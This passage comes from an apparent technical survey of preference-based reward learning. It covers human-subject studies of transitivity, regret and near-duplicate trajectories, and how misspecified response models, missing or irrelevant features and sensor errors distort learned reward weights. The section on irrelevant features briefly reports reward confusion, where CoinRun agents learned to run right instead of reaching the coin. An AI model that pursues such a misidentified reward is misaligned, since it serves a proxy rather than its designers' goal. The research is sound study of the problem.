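Those two figures come from judging the resulting behaviour by eye. Most of the other counts in the table are session lengths the researchers fixed in advance, so they show how much data a method received, not the minimum it needed. For a handful of well-chosen features, a budget of 50 to 100 answers seems reasonable, or fewer if the person can also give a demonstration.

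| Task and source | Features | How the algorithm chose pairs | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Bıyık and Sadigh | 4 | Volume removal, batches of ten | About 70 judged enough | 10 people |
| Ball tossing, Bıyık and Sadigh | 4 | Volume removal, batches of ten | About 100 judged enough | 10 people |
| Driving and ball tossing, Bıyık and colleagues | 4 | Information gain | 15 per task | 15 people |
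| Fetch arm, Bıyık and colleagues | 3 | Information gain | 15 | 12 people |
| Driving, ball tossing and Fetch arm, Biyik and colleagues | 4 | Information gain, batches of ten | 60 per task | Simulated, no errors |
| Swimming robot, Biyik and colleagues | 3 | Information gain, batches of ten | 60 | Simulated, no errors |
| Lunar lander, Biyik and colleagues | 6 | Information gain, batches of ten | 90 | Simulated, no errors |
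| Driving, Katz and colleagues | 4, plus 1 learned | Selected by the algorithm | 100 | 15 people |
| Simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues | None (neural network) | Disagreement between reward estimates | 700 per task | Contractors |

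## Do people answer as the model assumes?

Researchers have tested several of these assumptions on people, though often with something other than trajectories. Psychologists have studied transitivity with gambles, which a person can compare many times and then play for money. Robotics researchers have used short clips and simple paths to study what people judge and whether the other available options affect their choice.

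### Transitivity in choices between gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) asked Harvard undergraduates to choose between pairs of the following gambles. At the end of each session, each student played one of the gambles they had chosen.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
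| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in prize were easier to judge than small differences in chance. Tversky expected some students to compare neighbouring gambles by prize alone and to consider the chance of winning only when it differed a lot. The driver who picks the faster car unless the closeness differs too much follows the same kind of rule, which can produce a cycle of preferences.

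Tversky screened 18 students and kept the 8 whose first answers showed signs of this pattern. Someone answering at random would pass the screening about 16 per cent of the time, so about three of the 18 would be expected to pass by chance. The eight students compared each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five.

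One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent. Under the logistic model these log-odds add, so the student should have chosen a over e 99.7 per cent of the time, but did so only 15 per cent of the time.

In the same data, each student answered each pair 20 times. Two of those answers picked at random agree 59 per cent of the time, averaged over all eight students and ten pairs. This is consistent with the logistic model because the gambles were close in value, but the cycles are a problem for the model, since no fixed set of scores can produce them.

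The cycles also depended on the choice of gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students three sets of gambles in a single session and applied the same screening rule. The pattern appeared in 13 students with the original set, 6 when he doubled the gaps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he shrank the gaps in the prizes. Random answers would produce between 5 and 6 such students, so only the original set gives clear evidence of cycles. Tversky aimed to show that reliable cycles can occur, and did not claim that people's preferences are intransitive in general.

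### Changing preferences that look like cycles

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that much of the evidence for intransitivity could come from people whose preferences vary but are never circular, like the passenger who cares about speed one day and comfort or room another. They propose a test that allows a person's ranking to change, as long as it is transitive at every moment.

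If a person's choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, and she ranks x above y with probability p and y above z with probability q, then she does both with probability at least p + q − 1. Whenever she does both, she also ranks x above z, so she must choose x over z at least that often. For example, someone who chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, and y over z 90 per cent of the time, must choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. A rate of 70 per cent would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of transitive rankings could produce it.

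Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They concluded that violations of their condition occurred only about as often as chance would produce at a 5 per cent significance level.

The student with the 99.7 per cent prediction shows how much looser this condition is than the logistic model. The student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent of the time. These rates give the following predictions for a over e.

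| Condition | Chance of choosing a over e |
|---|---|
| Logistic model | 78% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Any mixture of transitive rankings | at least 30% |
| Observed | 15%, or 3 of 20 choices |

The observed rate is lower than all three predictions. But if the true rate were 30 per cent, a student would choose a over e three times or fewer in about one in nine sets of 20 choices, so the result is weak evidence against a mixture. It is overwhelming evidence against the logistic model, under which a student would almost never choose a so few times.

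The reply therefore supports transitivity but not the response model used in reward learning. The logistic model is a mixture of transitive rankings. It adds new Gumbel noise to fixed scores each time, which can change their order. A person whose weights change between questions does not fit this model, although she might pass the test of Regenwetter and colleagues.

Regenwetter and colleagues show that counting the cycles in a person's answers can be a misleading way to measure inconsistency. In a ranking of 102 items, reversing a single pair creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, and 100 cycles if they are at opposite ends.

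The dispute over gambles continued after 2011. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries for which the rule "pick the one more likely to pay more" leads to a cycle. Such a cycle arises among three lotteries with equally likely prizes of (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine combinations of prizes. Butler and Pogrebna report that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences over their lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice.

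These experiments show that people's choices can form cycles when small differences between the options are easy to ignore, but not how often this happens with trajectories. The risk seems greatest late in a session, when the algorithm shows pairs that have nearly equal reward but differ in several features. A viewer may then choose by whichever difference is easiest to see.

### Summed reward or regret in a delivery game

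Knox and colleagues tested whether people compare clips by their summed reward or by regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each step cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added 1 dollar and roadblocks subtracted 1. Because the researchers chose the reward themselves, they could test the response model without also estimating the reward.

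Suppose a van is five steps from its destination on ordinary road. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another, two steps away. Each clip costs 2 dollars, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 choice. The first clip has a regret of zero. The second leaves the van seven steps away, so the whole trip would cost 9 dollars instead of 5, a regret of 4. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

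After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs in random order and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and removed everyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people. For each model, they fitted only the scale of the reward and measured how well the model predicted held-out answers.

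| Model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. The last column converts the loss back into a probability, the geometric mean of p. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. This is partly because an answer of "same" counts as half a vote for each clip, so the loss on it is at least 0.69 for any model.

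Knox and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on how well either formula fit. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, either −1 or −2 dollars, people still favoured the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends as well as the rewards collected in between.

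The evidence for regret in particular is weaker, because *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that a model based on the change in expected return also fits human preferences better than summed reward does. People may be judging the decisions in a clip, or they may prefer clips that end in a promising position.

The delivery game is also a narrow test. All the answers concern one map where an action taken in a given position always has the same outcome, so we can't learn from them how people judge a bad decision that turns out well. The researchers gave people a goal in dollars, whereas someone who compares cars has her own idea of good driving. The filtering probably made the answers look more consistent than those of an ordinary group of users. However, the researchers designed the game so that the best route was hard to find from most positions, which should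 have counted against the regret model.

### Similar paths around an obstacle

Bobu and colleagues tested whether near-duplicates make softmax predictions inaccurate in practice by asking people to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. They recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded 3 who failed an attention check.

One group saw two equally short paths, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, plus a bad path through the obstacle as the attention check. In this group, 47.5 per cent chose the left path. The other 37 people saw the same paths and two more on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original right path. The researchers could use the first group's choices to work out how people value left relative to right, and then calculate what softmax predicts for the second group without knowing anyone's reward.

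| | Share choosing the left path |
|---|---|
| Softmax prediction | 23% |
| Prediction with the correction for similar paths | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the softmax prediction (p < 0.05), but not from the corrected one (p = 0.4). The first group had only about 40 people, so its 47.5 per cent could easily be off by 8 percentage points in either direction. Across that range, softmax would still predict only 18 to 29 per cent. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three paths on the right. Bobu and colleagues suggest that people cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle.

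Each person made only one choice, so the experiment shows how a group divides but cannot show how one person's answers vary. For example, adding paths on the right won't change the choice of someone who always goes left. The result is a good reason to distrust softmax for queries with many similar trajectories and for demonstrations, where the person in effect chooses from every possible motion, but it is not evidence against the softmax formula for pairs.

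### Differences between people

Two of the ten people in Bıyık and Sadigh's study differed from the rest in the driving task. One preferred collisions to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and found them acceptable if the car kept its speed.

Preferring a collision is strange but does not violate the model, which allows any weights. The near misses are more troubling because what the person saw in the clip differed from what the algorithm recorded, and the algorithm can only account for such answers by inferring a weaker dislike of being close to other cars. The weight estimates were also less certain for these two people than for the other eight.

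In the ball-tossing task, three people preferred the red basket and the others preferred the green one. Some of those who preferred green still thought a ball in the red basket was better than a miss. Others preferred a ball thrown far away to one in the red basket, because they saw the long throw as an attempt at the green basket. This second group was judging the intent of the throw, much as a regret model assumes, and none of the four features measures intent directly.

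Another group could not decide how to compare trajectories when a ball had dropped between the baskets, and the reward weights estimated from their answers remained much less certain. The response model treats their hesitation as a sign that the two trajectories have similar rewards. But someone with no rule for comparing two outcomes is not necessarily indifferent between them, and their answers may depend on whatever they notice first.

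These cases show that people differ and that the model can leave out their reasons, but the study was designed to demonstrate the algorithm, not to test the response model. Bıyık and Sadigh do not report how often people gave the same answer to a repeated pair, or whether answers became noisier towards the end of the 150 queries. Without these measurements, it is hard to tell whether an uncertain belief comes from careless answers, a missing feature or a change of mind.

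In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) also found that people differed on some features but not others. The learned weights varied widely between people for keeping to the centre of the lane and staying away from the edge of the road, but were very similar for speed and avoiding collisions.

In another of Basu's experiments, people drove in a simulator and later compared three cars without knowing that one copied their own driving. They tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, but thought they were picking their own style. Since people's choices can disagree with their self-descriptions, asking them how they drive is a poor way to check weights learned from their comparisons.

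Basu also looked for preferences that change during an interaction. A user might first want the car to let another driver merge, then become frustrated with that driver and want to overtake. To capture this, Basu asked linked questions about successive moments and learned two sets of weights for each person. The two sets did not differ significantly for individual users. This mildly supports the assumption of fixed weights, although a study can easily miss a small change.

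### Do the errors average out?

A response model can predict individual answers badly and still lead to good behaviour. If a person's mistakes are unrelated to the features, some will raise the estimate of a weight and others will lower it, and their effect will shrink as more answers are collected. On this view, the logistic model is a useful approximation even though nobody follows it exactly.

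User ratings in Basu's study support this defence. Most users gave high ratings to trajectories that were optimal under their learned weights, low ratings to trajectories optimised for altered versions of those weights, and the lowest ratings to one optimised for random weights. The learned weights therefore captured something that users recognised as good driving.

The delivery game also offers some support. Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 answers into sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each set with both models. With about 180 answers or more, the summed-reward model and the regret model always produced near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced it more often. The choice of model therefore matters most for smaller sets, and a person teaching a robot with a linear reward usually gives between 15 and 150 answers.

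But the good results for summed reward depended on which pairs people saw. Knox and colleagues collected a second round of answers solely to improve the summed-reward model. Without that round, the van trained with that model did worse than one moving at random. So more answers helped partly because they came from different pairs, not only because of averaging.

People's departures from the model may not be the only cause of that failure. On 100 randomly generated maps, Knox and colleagues had each model learn from answers it had generated itself, and the regret model still reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model. One weakness of summed reward is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant reward per step. The regret model's better predictions of held-out answers are therefore stronger evidence about how people answer than its better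 driving.

Averaging many answers cannot remove a mistake that most people make in the same direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about text. It cites an experiment in which people read about Linda, who was concerned with social justice as a student. Most people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Collecting more answers would only make an algorithm more confident in the error.

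Horter and colleagues object to a fixed β because it treats every departure from the reward as the same kind of random noise. They simulated the biased answers in their experiments, by default with three biased choices for every correct one, so the results do not measure how often people make systematic errors. The best evidence that people depart systematically from the reward when comparing trajectories comes from the delivery game, where their answers depended on where a clip started and ended. Collecting more answers about the same features will not correct for this dependence.

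Stable estimates don't prove that errors have cancelled either. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm and inferred weights from these demonstrations. The calculation requires a sample of alternative trajectories, so they repeated it with different samples to see how much the result changed. On one task, carrying a mug past a laptop, softmax was less stable than the corrected model when they used one person's demonstration and a small sample. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, softmax was more stable. They attribute this to a few unusual demonstrations dominating the softmax estimate, which makes it consistent as long as those few agree. They could not say whether the more stable estimate was also more accurate.

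## What happens to the learned reward when the assumptions fail?

The algorithm returns weights whether or not the logistic model describes the person, because nothing in the calculation checks this. As answers accumulate, maximum likelihood settles on the weights that maximise

L(w) = Σ ρ(ψ) [q(ψ) log σ(β w·ψ) + (1 − q(ψ)) log σ(−β w·ψ)]

The sum runs over the feature differences ψ shown to the person, where ρ(ψ) is the share of queries with difference ψ and q(ψ) is the real probability that the person picks the first trajectory. The weights with the highest L minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, averaged over the pairs shown. This divergence is a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the real ones.

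At the maximum, the prediction errors balance:

Σ ρ(ψ) [q(ψ) − p(ψ)] ψ = 0

where p(ψ) is the predicted probability. An overprediction on one pair can cancel an underprediction on another, so the fit can be wrong about every pair and still satisfy this condition.

If the model is right, the same weights fit every pair, and the distribution of pairs, ρ, affects only how quickly the algorithm finds them. If the model is wrong, the best-fitting weights depend on ρ, so two researchers who question the same person with different pairs can learn different rewards, however many answers they collect. Bayesian learning has the same problem, because with enough answers the posterior puts almost all its probability near the weights with the highest expected log-likelihood L, which also depends on ρ.

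### Errors that only change the scale

A wrong but constant β does little harm if the length of w is unconstrained, because the fitted weights scale to compensate, and scaling doesn't change how they rank trajectories.

When the length of the weight vector is fixed, assuming the wrong β changes how confident the algorithm becomes after an answer. When the belief was split evenly between three candidates, a single answer "B" to the query about A and B raised the probability of the true weights to 71 per cent at β = 5. An algorithm that assumes β = 20 raises it to 98 per cent, although a driver with β = 5 gives the opposite answer to this query 27 per cent of the time.

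The wrong response curve can also be harmless. Suppose errors depend only on the reward difference but don't follow the softmax curve, and the feature differences point equally often in every direction. Reflecting the feature differences across the line through the true weights leaves their distribution and the response probabilities unchanged, so the fitted weights must lie on that line. They have the right direction but may have the wrong length. The right direction is no longer guaranteed when the feature differences favor some directions, as they usually do when an algorithm selects the pairs. In the earlier example, such an imbalance combined with a constant error rate made speed and closeness look equally important.

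### Errors that tilt the weights

Errors that vary with the features are worse. Suppose the driver overlooks closeness in half of her viewings. In pairs that differ only in speed, she still picks the faster car 95 per cent of the time. In pairs that differ only in closeness, she picks the closer car 2 per cent of the time when she notices the difference and 50 per cent when she doesn't, which averages 26 per cent. The fit to these two kinds of pair is βw = (3, −1.05), so one unit of closeness offsets only 0.35 units of speed, when the true figure is 1.33. Adding an equal number of (1, 1) pairs, in which one car is one unit faster and one unit closer, raises the estimate to 0.66, about half the true value.

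Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, adversarially chosen biases can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and check their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

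The driving example shows how both results can hold. Suppose all queries have feature differences of (1, 1) or (1.01, 1). The true log-odds are −1 and −0.97. If a small bias moves the second to −1.03, the chance of picking the first trajectory in those pairs falls from 27.5 to 26.3 per cent, but the only weights that fit are now βw = (−3, 2), with both signs reversed. If the feature differences were instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same 0.06 bias in one log-odds would change one entry of βw by 0.06 and leave the other unchanged. Varied pairs therefore protect against misspecification as well as sampling error.

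Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared an algorithm given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with one that always assumed softmax choice at β = 10. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see the better one further away. Under the softmax model, her choice implies that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. These simulated people acted instead of comparing clips, so the size of the damage may not carry over to comparisons, but the mechanism does, because an algorithm that doesn't account for what a person overlooked will attribute her choice to her values.

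### Two people and one set of weights

Suppose two people each follow the model exactly with β = 5, one with weights (0.6, −0.8) and the other with (0.96, −0.28). Each answers half the queries, and a researcher pools the answers.

| Feature difference | First person picks A | Second person picks A | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 26.9% | 96.8% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| (2, 2) | 11.9% | 99.9% | 55.9% | 0.24 |

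With a single set of weights, the log-odds must double when the feature difference doubles, but here they halve. The second person was already almost certain to pick A, so a larger difference hardly changes her answers, but the first person could still become more certain of B.

If the researcher shows only the (1, 1) pairs, the fitted weights add up to 0.096. With only the (2, 2) pairs they add up to 0.024, and with equal numbers of both, 0.038. None of the fits recovers the average of the two people's own sums, which is 0.24. A fit to the (1, 1) pairs predicts that A wins 72 per cent of the (2, 2) comparisons, but A wins 56 per cent. This large error is easy to miss because, with 100 answers to each kind of pair, the departure from doubling is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero.

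The choice of pairs also changes the learned exchange rate. Each row of the next table shows the fit to equal numbers of two kinds of pair.

| Feature differences shown | Fitted βw | Units of speed that offset one unit of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3.55, −2.11) | 0.59 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (2.59, −2.11) | 0.81 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (3.55, −3.07) | 0.86 |

All three fits reproduce the pooled answers to their own pairs perfectly, because two weights can match any two log-odds. But when one trajectory is 0.7 units faster and one unit closer than another, the first fit scores it higher and the other two score it lower. Together, the two people choose it 50.3 per cent of the time. A good fit on the kind of pairs used for training is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. Testing the weights on pairs with a different mix of features is more informative.

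### Limited attention

When attention differs between queries, the log-odds generally no longer sum to zero around every cycle, so no fixed set of item scores can reproduce the answers. The algorithm still returns scores, and Xing works out what they converge to.

If the answers are close to 50–50, the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares problem. It finds the scores whose differences best match the observed log-odds, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Any cyclic part of the log-odds, such as a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A, does not affect the scores.

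This can reverse a ranking even if most people answer each question correctly. In Xing's three-item example, the log-odds were 0.4 for first over second, 2.0 for second over third and 0.4 for first over third. With equal numbers of each pair, the fitted scores are about 0.98, 1.11 and 0. The second item ranks highest because it beats the third by such a wide margin, although most people prefer the first item to either of the others. In the least-squares approximation, the fit recovers the right order only if people compare the first and second items more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

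Even a better algorithm could not recover the true reward from the same answers without further assumptions. Xing proves that if β and the bias can both vary freely between pairs, any reward can fit the answers. Even without a bias, any reward that ranks each pair as the majority does will fit, given suitable values of β.

Low attention also makes answers less informative, since the information in each answer is proportional to β². Suppose two trajectories differ in reward by 0.2, and we want to know which is better with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, we need at least 4 answers at β = 5 and at least 82 at β = 1, while no number is enough at β = 0.

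In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, cycles accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). But using the best-fitting single score for each language model lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss was also noise. The cycles could also come from pooling votes from many people and prompts.

A second data set gives more direct evidence that β varies. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the researchers knew the true difference each time. The fitted β varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one full step of true difference. People may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it, so this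 does not prove that gaze biases the choice. Judging angles is simpler than judging driving, but if β varies this much between people on the simpler task, it probably varies when they judge driving too.

### Pointing the person to neglected features

If the assumptions fail because people overlook something, a robot could tell them what to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) do this in *Asking Smarter Questions* for a robot that has already received some demonstrations.

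1. The robot sorts the features into those the person taught well, those she neglected and those irrelevant to the task. It detects neglect from the statistics of the demonstrations, and a language model judges relevance.
2. It builds a new starting belief. For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations showed. For neglected ones, it discards the demonstrations and starts from a flat belief. For irrelevant ones, it concentrates the weights near zero.
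3. It selects queries by information gain. Most of the uncertainty now lies in the neglected features, so the selected pairs mainly differ in those.
4. It names the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on it. When it updates the belief, it gives each feature its own β and sets this to zero for all the features it didn't name.

The baseline also started from the demonstrations and selected queries by information gain, but it treated the demonstrations as reliable for every feature. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the trajectories that each method ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the new belief beat the baseline by 13.0 per cent after 5 queries and by 11.3 per cent after 10. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, came from a single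 combination after 4 queries, so the averages are a better guide for designers.

Twelve people then answered queries about the coffee task under four conditions: with the new belief, with the explanation, with both, and with neither. Each change alone significantly improved the learned reward, by a similar amount, and the two together improved it most. The explanation also made the queries easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

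These results are encouraging for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants what the robot should prioritise, so the test measured how well people could convey an assigned reward. A program supplied the faulty demonstrations, and the robot was given the exact feature they neglected. In the simulations, where the robot had to infer the neglected features, it sometimes included a well-taught feature among them and discarded good information.

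The explanations can also hurt performance after the first few queries. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined. In all the settings Merker and colleagues tested, the baseline levelled off at a lower performance with explanations than without them. They trace this to the limit on the length of w. Suppose the driver's demonstrations taught the robot about speed, and the explanation has her judge closeness alone. If her answers push the closeness weight to −0.9, a limit of 1 leaves at most 0.44 for the speed weight, whatever the demonstrations showed. Her answers can't correct this, because she never weighs speed against closeness. One participant raised the same difficulty and wasn't sure how much to favour the named feature over the others.

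The obvious fix is to widen the instruction once the neglected feature is clearer, but Merker and colleagues leave this to future work. Until someone tests it, it seems sensible to use such explanations for a few queries and then return to ordinary trade-offs.

### Missing and irrelevant features

Directing attention cannot help with a feature that the designer left out. Suppose a driver's true weights are 0.6 for speed and −0.8 for closeness to other cars, but the designer lists only speed. If all the clips come from dense traffic, where each extra unit of speed brings an extra unit of closeness, her answers perfectly fit a speed weight of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. On an open road, a planner with this weight would drive as slowly as it could, although she likes speed.

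A missing feature does less damage if it varies independently of the listed ones. Suppose the faster car is one unit faster in every pair, but 0.5 units closer in half of the pairs and 0.5 units further away in the rest. At β = 5, the driver picks the faster car 73 per cent of the time in the first group and 99 per cent in the second. Fitting speed alone gives a βw of 1.83 instead of 3, so the learned preference for speed has the right sign but is too weak.

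Irrelevant features create the opposite problem. If the faster car in every pair is also redder by the same amount, the answers determine only the sum of the speed and redness weights. A penalty on squared weights then splits the 0.6 into 0.3 for each, and the learned reward gives a slow red car the same score as a fast grey one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and cites a similar failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, and agents could learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

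Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such failures systematically and found that irrelevant features, noisy answers and a partly hidden state can each make the algorithm more likely to learn the wrong reward. Optimising a wrong reward also leads the robot to behaviour unlike the kind that people compared, where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. High accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore be misleading, because those pairs contain the same coincidences as the training pairs, while the planner can choose trajectories where they don't hold.

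### Features that the robot measures wrongly

Sometimes the designer lists the right features but the robot cannot measure them well. In a kitchen test by Merker and colleagues, one feature was the distance from the robot's hand to the centre of the stove. The stove is large, so the hand could pass near its edge and still be measured as some distance away.

The effect on the weights depends on the kind of error. A sensor that always reports half the true closeness only doubles the closeness weight, and the reward remains correct as long as the robot keeps the same sensor. Random error in closeness does more harm. If it varies as much as closeness itself and is unrelated to speed, and the answers are fairly near 50–50, the fitted closeness weight shrinks by about half while the speed weight barely changes. A unit of closeness then seems to be worth about 0.67 units of speed instead of 1.33,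 and collecting more answers will not correct this.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a harder case, in which the robot must infer a hidden state from a series of observations. The robot keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation, using a learned and slightly wrong model of how the world changes. The learner computes trajectory features from these probabilities, but the person's answers depend on the features that a correct model would have given, so the learner fits a logistic curve to the wrong inputs.

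The bound on the error in the weights has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. The other depends on the error in the state probabilities, and more comparisons do not reduce it. With the chosen settings, this second part shrinks with the square root of the probability error, so halving it requires cutting the probability error to a quarter. The bound also assumes that the effect of past errors on the probabilities fades fast enough, which may not happen when the state changes almost predictably.

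The sensor example shows that the error can persist, but an upper bound cannot prove that it does. In simulations with up to 50,000 comparisons, Zolnouri and Cayci found that the learned weights improved with more comparisons and were generally worse when the features were less accurate. They added errors directly to the features instead of running the full inference, and none of the comparisons came from people. In practice, beyond some point, a better sensor or state estimate helps more than additional comparisons.

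### Changing β from one answer to the next

If some answers are less reliable than others, the algorithm can give them a smaller β. Since the answers alone cannot reveal β for each query, the information has to come from elsewhere. Horter and colleagues get it from a language model that estimates D, the probability that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which they start to distrust an answer and k controls how sharply β falls. The estimate concerns the chosen option and not only the question, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps a high β.

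Language models were trained on a large set of questions designed to trigger biases, with labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. With a fixed β, the trained model gave the correct answer less than 2 per cent of the time. With a varying β, it did so 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before any training. The gain depended heavily on how accurately the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point.

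This is good evidence that the method works when a judge can spot the errors. But the biased labels were synthetic and each question had a known correct answer, so it doesn't show whether the method works for trajectories or with real annotators. A low β also only reduces a biased answer's influence. At the start of training, three biased answers with β = 0.1 together move the weights about 0.3 times as far as one answer with β = 1, still in the wrong direction. Response times might replace the judge for robot trajectories if they prove informative there.

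### Separating people and asking for reasons

If the researcher knows who gave each answer, a simple remedy for pooling is to fit separate weights for each person, though each fit then has fewer answers. A mixture model is a compromise that assumes a few types of people and estimates each type's weights and share of the population. In the two-person example, it could explain why the log-odds fall from 0.48 to 0.24.

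If each person answers only once and anonymously, however, those two numbers cannot determine the three unknowns, which are the share of the first type and the sum of the weights for each type. Identifying the mixture requires more varied pairs or several answers per person. Giving each rater separate weights improved Barreto and colleagues' predictions for simulated raters, but Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit for real people who judged text. Separate weights seem most worthwhile with one person and one robot, where there is no reason to pool answers across people.

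Another option is to ask people which feature decided their answer, which Merker and colleagues mention among earlier extensions of preference queries. This would help with the driver who sometimes overlooks closeness. If she picks A "because it was faster" and doesn't mention the other car, the algorithm could leave closeness out of that update. But for many trade-offs, the question adds little. If the algorithm has already learned that she likes speed and dislikes closeness, and she picks the slower B over A, the reason must be closeness.

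Asking people for their reasons also relies on them knowing those reasons, and Basu's participants tended to be wrong about which driving style they had picked. So it is better to treat a stated reason as another noisy answer than as a fact about the reward weights.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also keep the model and try to get people to answer the way it assumes, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and others propose in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The aim is to change how people turn their values into answers without changing the values. For example, if the algorithm compares summed rewards, the instructions could tell people to judge only what happens within the clip and ignore where the car ends up.

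Some evidence suggests that instructions can usefully shift answers. The explanations in the coffee study improved the learned reward within ten queries. The instruction to favour upright clips also seems to have helped the Ant robot that Christiano and colleagues trained.

The instruction about standing upright told people what to prefer instead of helping them express a preference they already had. The coffee study could not have detected any influence on preferences, because the participants were conveying goals that the researchers had given them. Asking a driver who has her own preferences to "please focus on closeness" might make her notice the car behind, or it might persuade her that closeness matters more than she had thought, and her answers would look much the same either way.
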